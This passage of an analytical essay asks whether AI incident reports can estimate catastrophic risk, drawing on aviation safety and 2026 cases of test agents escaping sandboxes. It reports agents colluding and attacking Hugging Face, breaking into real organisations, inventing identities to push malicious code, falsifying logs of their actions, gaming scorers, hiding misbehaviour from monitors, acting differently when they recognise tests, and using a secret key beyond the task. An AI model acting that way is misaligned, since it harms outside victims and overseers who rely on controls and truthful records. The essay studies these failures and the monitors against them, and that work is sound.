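But few of those requests involve exposure to the hazard. A model that suggests a recipe has no opportunity to cause a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues say the risk depends on what the model can reach, what it has permission to do and how critical the systems it works with are. A customer-service chatbot cannot set up new computers for itself, but a model with access to a cloud computing platform might. A billion conversations with the chatbot without incident are therefore weak evidence about the model on the cloud platform.

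### Aircraft change too

Airlines also replace their equipment, but experience with earlier aircraft types still helps them with new ones. Experience with one AI model might likewise help with the next.

Past incident data remains useful in aviation partly because much stays the same from one aircraft to the next. The runway, the weather and the maintenance van do not depend on which aircraft is landing, so nearly all the evidence about stray vehicles carries over. Engineers also reuse parts. For example, what Douglas learned about jackscrew wear on the DC-9 was still relevant to the MD-80. When engineers change a part, they can usually identify it and work out what else the change affects.

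Applying incident data from earlier systems to a new one fails when people misjudge whether a fault will have the same effect in both. Years of harmless sensor faults on earlier airliners did not show what the same fault would do on the 737 MAX.

Listing what has changed is much harder for an AI model. A model has billions or trillions of internal values, which training adjusts together, and researchers often cannot trace why a given input led to a given output. In the GPT-4o case, the developer knew which training changes it had made but did not foresee their combined effect.

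Reports about permissions, missing logs or weak human checks should keep their value longer than reports about one model's behavior, because more of their lessons can apply to later models. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that had remote access to a user's computer and altered it until it no longer worked. One remedy is to give agents fewer permissions, which remains sensible whichever model comes next.

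Even these lessons can become outdated, because a more capable AI model may find a way past a barrier that stopped its predecessor, whereas a new type of aircraft does not help a van driver get through a locked gate. Developers would therefore have to retest the barriers whenever they install a stronger model.

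## The view that AI still produces many informative incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute each discovered that AI agents under test had attacked or tried to deceive outsiders. None of the three organisations has reported an injury. Similar mistakes in setting up the tests contributed to all three cases.

These cases are the best evidence that AI is still at Amalberti's early stage. It produces many failures short of catastrophe, often with causes that people can recognise and fix. If this view is right, one more report should be worth much more in AI than in aviation.

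### Three discoveries in one month

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the largest case in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, and each agent was meant to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and they wanted to learn how to fool the program that scored them.

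OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the connection open.

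The third case came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one hacking exercise. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent invented online identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

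| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Impossible for many agents | Intended target out of reach in some runs | Seemed impossible in some runs |
| The internet | Agents got out through an unknown flaw | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Usual safeguards against hacking | Reduced | Off | Off |
| How the testers found out | After Hugging Face had contacted the FBI | By searching old records after OpenAI's disclosure | From an alert about unusual data transfers |

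Engineers can check before a test that every task has a solution and that the network is closed, and they can monitor the agents during the test. Unsolvable tasks, open networks and unmonitored agents, like the airline's monthly hazard, should therefore be among the first faults that reporting removes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also includes difficult tasks "without a safe exit" in its explanation.

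Milder versions of the failure had come before the Hugging Face incident, as one had at Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island. By May 2026, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some of the agents had escaped from sandboxes or tried to hide what they had done. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the Hugging Face investigation mentions OpenAI's statement that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

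### What one disclosure was worth

Anthropic began its search and stopped its hacking tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure. By the next day it had found all three incidents, one of which had gone undetected since April. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. The two victims Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything either.

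Anthropic already had the records, and OpenAI's disclosure gave it a reason to search them. This 2026 warning passed between two rival companies and led to a discovery within three days, whereas the United crew's warning in 1974 never reached TWA's pilots.

The first search missed some records that Anthropic later found while gathering records for METR, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring given the size of the scan, but less so because an earlier automated search had missed one of the four.

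### Comparing 8% with one in a million

AISI counted incidents in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, which shows that there are plenty of incidents to study. The rate cannot place AI on Amalberti's scale, even though it is 82,000 times the 10⁻⁶ of an ultra-safe system, because that figure is for catastrophic accidents. Aviation would also look alarming by a count like AISI's, since 94% of the audited IranAir flights had errors.

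The 8% is also an average over models with very different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. Five other models stayed within bounds in all 44 of their combined runs, which by the rule of three is consistent with a rate as high as about 7%. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI traced most of the 19 actions to a single line of activity by one agent.

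The choice of exposure measure matters even more. Anthropic's first figures give one break-in per 23,500 runs. Adding the January run and dividing by all 481 million transcripts gives a rate of one in 69 million, which is below Dekker's supposed limit of 10⁻⁷. This does not mean the models had become 3,000 times safer, because about 98% of the transcripts in the larger scan showed no sign of internet access and so involved little exposure to this hazard.

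These figures do not show how often the behaviour occurs in public use. The testers told the agents to hack something, weakened or removed the usual safeguards, and ran difficult tasks many times. Some tests are designed to provoke the behaviour. For example, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test that could not be solved any other way.

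Converting a test rate into a deployment rate requires at least two more numbers. If one public task in 1,000 resembles AISI's exercise and safeguards stop 99.9% of the harmful actions, the 8% becomes 8 in 100 million tasks. If one task in 100 resembles the exercise and safeguards stop only 90%, it becomes 8 in 100,000, a thousand times higher. All four assumed values are invented, and the incident reports do not supply real ones. The test rate could also be too low, if models behave better when they recognise a test.

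The incidents are more useful as clues, which is how Macrae's airline investigators used reports. Anthropic believed its contractor's test environment was sealed, but six runs showed that it was not. AISI had not thought it necessary to tell well-trained models to leave real people alone. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one investigator of the Hugging Face attack called it a major warning shot and perhaps the last, but whether such incidents foretell worse ones is a separate question.

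### What changed, and what happened again

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the changes that the reports led to over the following month. The company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of those models' training. It also built a monitor that blocks an attempted escape before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. It asked outside testers to confirm that every task has a solution, watch runs live, and phrase limits as instructions ("do not access the internet") rather than as claims that might be false ("you have no internet access").

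AISI adopted similar measures, with tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, according to Nolan (2026), and announced better isolation and more monitoring.

There is some evidence that newer models behave better. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause of the original behaviour, but it suspects that changes in training explain part of the difference. A rate of 30% is still high, even for a simulation built to provoke the failure.

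The new monitors also have gaps. The live ones reliably caught the behaviour from the incidents, but Anthropic built them with those incidents in mind. Another kind, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model had described the real systems as simulated. During the spring, Anthropic had also found problems in more than 10% of its training environments, and human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings as false alarms.

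OpenAI then had another, similar failure. On 20 September, less than a month after the company published its account of the Hugging Face attack, an agent escaped from its sandbox during training and reached an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the upgrades were insufficient and that OpenAI paused training again.

California has since sued the company. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that OpenAI detected the September escape within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours before reviewers intervened. In July, OpenAI had taken at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible. If the allegation is correct, OpenAI had become much faster at detection but still had no automatic way to stop the run.

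The recurrence suggests that the remedies were inadequate, but it also supports the claim that AI is at an early stage. OpenAI learned within weeks that its changes were not enough, whereas an airline that changes a procedure may need decades of flights to learn from its accidents whether the change worked. When failures are as frequent as OpenAI's, people can test a remedy, correct it and test it again while they still remember why they chose it.

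### What the public databases hold

People outside these companies have to rely mainly on what becomes public. Two of the best-known collections of public incidents are the AI Incident Database and the monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

Sidhu and colleagues explain that the AI Incident Database accepts cases in which an AI system is implicated in alleged harm or "near harm" to people, property or the environment. Members of the public can submit cases, and a leaderboard encourages them to send more. The OECD monitor instead searches reputable news media. The OECD reserves the word "incident" for events that lead to actual harm, including violations of rights, and uses "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Many of its incidents would therefore count as accidents in aviation, and its hazards include near misses.

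Researchers have used such collections to find recurring kinds of harm and to compare them with the risks that developers expected. But the collections include only events that somebody noticed, made public and thought worth reporting. A spectacular failure at a famous company is much more likely to appear than a quiet one inside a small firm. The number of entries can also grow because journalists have become more interested in AI. And since nobody knows how many times AI has been used, nobody can calculate a rate of incidents per use.

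An event can also count as one incident or many, and Sidhu and colleagues list this ambiguity among the field's unsolved problems. The attack on Hugging Face by 700 agents, for example, could be one incident or 700. The AI Incident Database offers several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection.

An entry in the OECD monitor shows how much detail gets lost. The short, AI-written summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the break-ins to misconfigured test environments, which was roughly Anthropic's first explanation. The company later concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, so a reader who relied on the entry would fix the test environments without addressing the models' behavior.

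Companies may also disclose only some of their incidents. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of its agents, but had made only 27 public. If so, a database built from news reports could have included at most a third of them. No court has tested the claim, and the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI denies neglecting safety and says every large developer faces such risks.

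The lawsuit may make other companies less willing to disclose their failures, as publicity did in Florida's hospitals. Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They say this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

### What an investigator would need

Even an accurate news report usually has too little detail to show why an agent failed. Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes into three groups: how developers built and trained the system, the conditions it was working in, and the agent's errors in understanding the situation or deciding what to do. To identify the cause, an investigator needs logs of what the agent did, documents about the system or access to it, and details of the tools it was using. Public databases rarely hold these, because the most useful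 records, such as the user's instructions and the agent's written reasoning, can be private or commercially sensitive.

The Anthropic case shows why logs alone may not be enough to explain an incident. In the transcripts, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first took this as the explanation. Researchers later showed the same evidence, piece by piece, to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to identify the systems as real. The researchers also reran the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. These experiments required running the model, which is why METR wants outside investigators to have that access.

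AI agents can also tamper with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts from the Hugging Face case and found that agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in about 7% of them. The cases they found were small trials and easy to spot, but investigators need at least one record that the agents cannot alter.

Thorough investigations take a lot of work. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, but still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Mills's unnamed sources say that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are reviewing tens of thousands of incidents, most with no known harm and some from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour. If 20,000 incidents each took three people six days, the work would occupy about 1,600 people for a year. If each took one person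 an hour, it would occupy about 12. As in the English health service, people who can decide which reports matter are scarce.

### What companies have to report

Laws on AI incidents mostly select reports by the harm already done.

| Law | Events that companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
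| California's SB 53 | Theft of or tampering with a model's internal values, or loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. An earlier version set the threshold at the death or serious injury of 100 people, or a billion dollars of damage.

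California's clause on deception is the main exception to the rule that an incident must cause harm before it has to be reported. It applies if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The European rules are more detailed about what a report should contain. A 2025 draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models called for the chain of events and a root cause analysis, but Ezell and colleagues point out that the EU had not explained how to do that analysis.

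On a plain reading, few of the 2026 cases would meet California's definition. Nobody died or was injured. The agent in AISI's test deceived a software maintainer, not its developer, and Anthropic found no attempt by its models to evade oversight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face come closest, because they tried to falsify records of their work, but lawyers could dispute whether this materially increased catastrophic risk. Regulators would have learned of most of these events only because the companies chose to publish them.

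A reporting threshold based on harm can make data scarce even when failures are common. Suppose that agents escape from their sandboxes 10,000 times a year and that one escape in 2,000 injures somebody. If the law requires companies to report only injuries, the regulator receives five reports a year, and only the companies know about the other 9,995 escapes. If better safeguards then prevent 90% of escapes, the regulator receives one report every two years, and its records look like those of an ultra-safe industry even though agents still escape 1,000 times a year.

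Aviation and nuclear power have a lower reporting threshold, so European pilots and American nuclear plants must report some events that did no harm. Some researchers want AI companies to report near misses as well. Sidhu and colleagues also record the objection that this would burden both the companies and the authorities. Tens of thousands of incident reports would certainly burden them if officials had to read each one closely.

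Regulators could ask for a few standard facts about every escape or attempted deception, and for full logs only in the most dangerous cases. The NRC screens plant reports in a similar way, but an AI regulator would first need a way to tell how close an incident came to disaster.

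## Can small AI failures be used to estimate the risk of large ones?

The NRC can judge how close an event came to disaster because its engineers have a model of how a reactor core melts. AI developers have no comparable model of a catastrophe, but unlike nuclear engineers, they can put an AI model in the same situation a thousand times and count how often it misbehaves.

People disagree about whether AI incidents provide usable data on risk, and therefore about whether counts of small failures reveal much about catastrophes. Estimating a large risk from small failures can involve extrapolating from a few uses to many, from mild failures to severe ones, and from today's model to its successor. Researchers have made the most progress on extrapolating from a few uses to many.

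### From a thousand queries to a million

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a model's answers vary at random. A model that refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times may comply the next time. The paper defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. If this probability is 1 in 10,000, a tester who asks once will almost certainly record a pass. The elicitation probability shows how close that pass was to a failure, much as the NRC's score does for a reactor event.

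Most queries have tiny elicitation probabilities and a few have much larger ones, so a large deployment will probably include worse queries than a small test did. To predict how much worse, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the statistics of floods and other rare extremes. They convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Among the highest scores, theory suggests that its logarithm should follow a nearly straight line,

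ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds,

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a,

and converting back gives the forecast for the worst of n queries, e^(−e^(−ψ(n))).

The formula implies that each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the logarithm of the worst probability by the same fraction. Suppose the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 query has 10⁻⁴. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should fall to about 2.7 at 10,000 queries, 1.8 at 100,000 and 1.2 at a million. The worst query in a million would elicit the behavior about one time in 15. If the second measurement had been about three times lower, at 10⁻⁴·⁵, the forecast would be one in 79.

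To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. For most of these tests they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

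A smaller but more realistic test used whole answers sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

They also gave a model up to 100,000 sets of instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, resist being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. Their predictions of the highest probability that the model would choose this option were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when no instructions in the test set had made the bad option the more likely choice, which is the case developers most need to forecast. The model may also act differently as an agent than its multiple-choice answers suggest.

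A harmful answer can be likely over many queries even if no single query is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) examines cases where they don't. If some kind of prompt occurs once in 100 million, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, but ten billion real prompts will contain about a hundred. In one experiment with toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the forecast underestimated the worst result for all eleven models tested. The paper proposes training models so that a small sample of their behaviour better predicts a larger one. This would make the models easier to assess, but not necessarily safer.

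Other work reduces the number of samples needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. That many samples from the model under test would usually contain no harmful answer, so the method samples from an unsafe model and corrects for the difference. For example, the unsafe model might give a harmful answer one time in ten, and the model under test might be 1,000 times less likely to give the same answer. 500 samples would then yield about 50 harmful answers, each counted as a thousandth of one.

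*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports estimates of how often twelve models consume extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimates varied substantially with both the model and the kind of prompt, so even with better measurement, a developer would have to measure again when either changed.

All these methods predict further instances of a behaviour that researchers have already defined. They do not show whether a model that often oversteps its instructions in small ways is likely to do something much worse.

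### From mild failures to severe ones

OpenAI has some data on this question from a method described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had two models redo the last step of each, while another AI system imitated the tools they used. An automated monitor rated any misbehaviour from 1 to 4.

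| Severity | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2, such as overstating confidence | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| 3, such as disabling a monitor or deleting cloud data without asking | 73 flags (0.135%) | 34 flags (0.063%) |
| 4, part of a broader misaligned plan | None | None |

Astra, the newer model, had 30% fewer mild flags and 53% fewer serious ones. Someone who saw only the mild flags could therefore have correctly guessed that serious ones had fallen, but not by how much. Flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more common, so a manager who watched only the total number of flags would have missed a problem that was getting worse.

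There is no reason to expect the rate to fall by the same factor from each severity level to the next, because level 4, the most severe, involves a plan, while the lower levels usually involve haste or a loose reading of instructions. For Astra, serious flags were about 217 times rarer than mild ones. If level 4 behaviour were rarer than serious flags by the same factor, it would occur about once in 350,000 tasks. But by the rule of three, the rate could be as high as about 1 in 18,000, so a company that ran ten million similar tasks could not rule out about 550 cases.

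### Models that recognise a test

Test results are a poor guide to real use if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined Astra before its release, and OpenAI published the results. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples, up from 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and in 50.6% at Astra's highest setting. Apollo considers the low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about the model because Astra often recognised the tests and because Apollo had only three days to run them.

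Tests could underestimate the rate of misbehaviour by a little or a lot. Suppose a model recognises half of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. If it is equally likely to recognise tests in which it would otherwise misbehave and tests in which it wouldn't, the true rate is only twice the measured rate. If it recognises exactly those tests in which it would otherwise misbehave, the measured rate is zero, however dangerous the model is.

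Testers can reduce the problem by using realistic tasks. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of cases. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is reassuring, but OpenAI could exclude only the tasks in which a model wrote down its suspicion. OpenAI also found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and reveals less of its own misbehaviour there.

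A model may also behave worse in a test because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Such a test would exaggerate the danger if the model could always tell a simulation from the real world. Anthropic's Mythos 5 could not always do this, since it described real systems as simulated while it attacked them.

### From one model to the next

In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a controlled comparison based on that summer's incidents, described in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI gave models a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access appeared to have been left open by accident. Other AI systems simulated everything the models could reach, and the testers switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The testers then counted supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other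 people use.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Using Sol's rate to predict Astra's would have underestimated it by a factor of more than four. The result is good evidence that the rate of a dangerous behaviour can rise sharply between successive models, but it does not show how often either model would attack real software.

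The wording of the task mattered even more than the model. In an earlier count that OpenAI published, AISI found that Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500, about a thirtieth as often, when they ruled it out more explicitly.

Most of OpenAI's own tests also pointed the other way.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
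| Completed a simulated supply-chain attack (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Attacked a forbidden decoy during very hard hacking problems (OpenAI) | 55.4% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access restriction (OpenAI) | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work (OpenAI) | 18.8% | 3.4% |

The difference between the top two rows is surprising, because both tests gave an agent a very hard hacking task and an opportunity to attack something out of bounds. OpenAI built the decoy test after the Hugging Face attack. It says it did not train Astra on such decoys, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Perhaps Astra learned to leave a test's own systems alone, but not outside software. Whatever the reason, a model can improve on average and still become more dangerous in one kind of situation.

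Some failure rates do stay fairly stable from one model to the next. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports how often models broke the rules of AISI's hacking exercises. Three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated in 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% of runs. But although GPT-5.5 and Sol committed this milder failure about equally often, only Sol completed supply-chain attacks in the later simulation. With two models and two different tests, this only suggests that mild cheating may be a poor predictor of serious attacks.

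A more capable model can also cause accidents that its predecessor could not. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network that its designers had hardened and left without a planted route for attackers. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its target in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while Sol never succeeded, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A long record of Sol's failures would have been a very poor guide to what Astra could do.

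The result has important limits. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, and that no security team was there to respond. But Sol failed the same task, so the difference between the models is probably real.

A more capable model can be more dangerous even if it misbehaves less often. Suppose an older model tries to escape its sandbox in 5% of runs and succeeds once in every 1,000 attempts, while its successor tries in 1% of runs but succeeds once in every ten attempts. The successor escapes 20 times as often. An incident report is therefore much more useful if it records both what the agent attempted and which barrier stopped it.

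### Four tests for three hazards

Whether small failures are a good guide to large ones depends on the hazard. Four tests help to sort hazards: whether incidents are frequent enough to study, whether they share causes with the accident people want to prevent, whether lessons from one model hold for the next, and whether people could recover from the first accident and learn from it. The classification below is the author's inference from the evidence, not a published finding.

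| Test | Agents exceeding their permissions | Everyday harm to users | Irrecoverable loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | High | High | No accidents; some possible precursors |
| Shared causes | Likely for many accidents | Yes, because the incidents are the harm | Unknown |
| Stability across models | Poor for rates, better for remedies | Partial | Probably poor |
| Recoverability | Usually | Usually for society, not always for the victim | None |
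| Would more reports help? | Yes, if they are detailed | Yes, especially where monitors miss the harm | Yes for finding weaknesses, no for showing that the risk is low |

Reports about agents that exceed their permissions are probably the most valuable right now. These failures also happen outside hacking tests. In OpenAI's replay, for example, the user asked Astra only to investigate duplicate notifications, but it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. A company that reads about this can restrict its agents' access to such keys, and the restriction should still help after the model is replaced.

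The weakest part of this rating is the claim that mild and serious failures share causes. Researchers could check it by comparing mild and serious AI failures, as Wright did with railway incidents, using the causes that Ezell and colleagues list.

Estimating the risk of everyday harms, such as false information or bad advice, requires much less extrapolation, because the reported event is usually the one people want to prevent. OpenAI already tests new models on conversations that users flagged for factual errors, and found that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to repeat the flagged mistakes.

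People still need to send such reports because automated monitors miss a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. Users miss some harms too. Ezell and colleagues point out that people may give good ratings to answers that are agreeable but wrong, so a flattering model can do harm without attracting complaints. Developers would learn more about those harms by checking a random sample of ordinary conversations than by waiting for more reports. Reports of bad advice, however numerous, are also unlikely to help developers judge whether an agent could escape their control.

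The risk of irrecoverable loss of control is the hardest to estimate from small failures. Escapes and attempts to deceive developers may be precursors, but nobody knows what fraction of them could grow into a catastrophe, and that fraction may change with each model. Multiplying the number of escapes by a guess at this fraction would give an estimate no more reliable than the guess.

More reports can still reduce the risk, because a single escape that a monitor missed can reveal a fault in the monitor. Companies and regulators should therefore investigate each serious escape closely, even if it did no harm, and should not treat fewer such escapes as evidence that a more capable model is safe.

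They must also look for failures that have not happened yet. AISI considers information from past incidents valuable for assessing new models, but warns that finding failures absent from earlier models "remains an urgent and open technical question", as quoted by Help Net Security.
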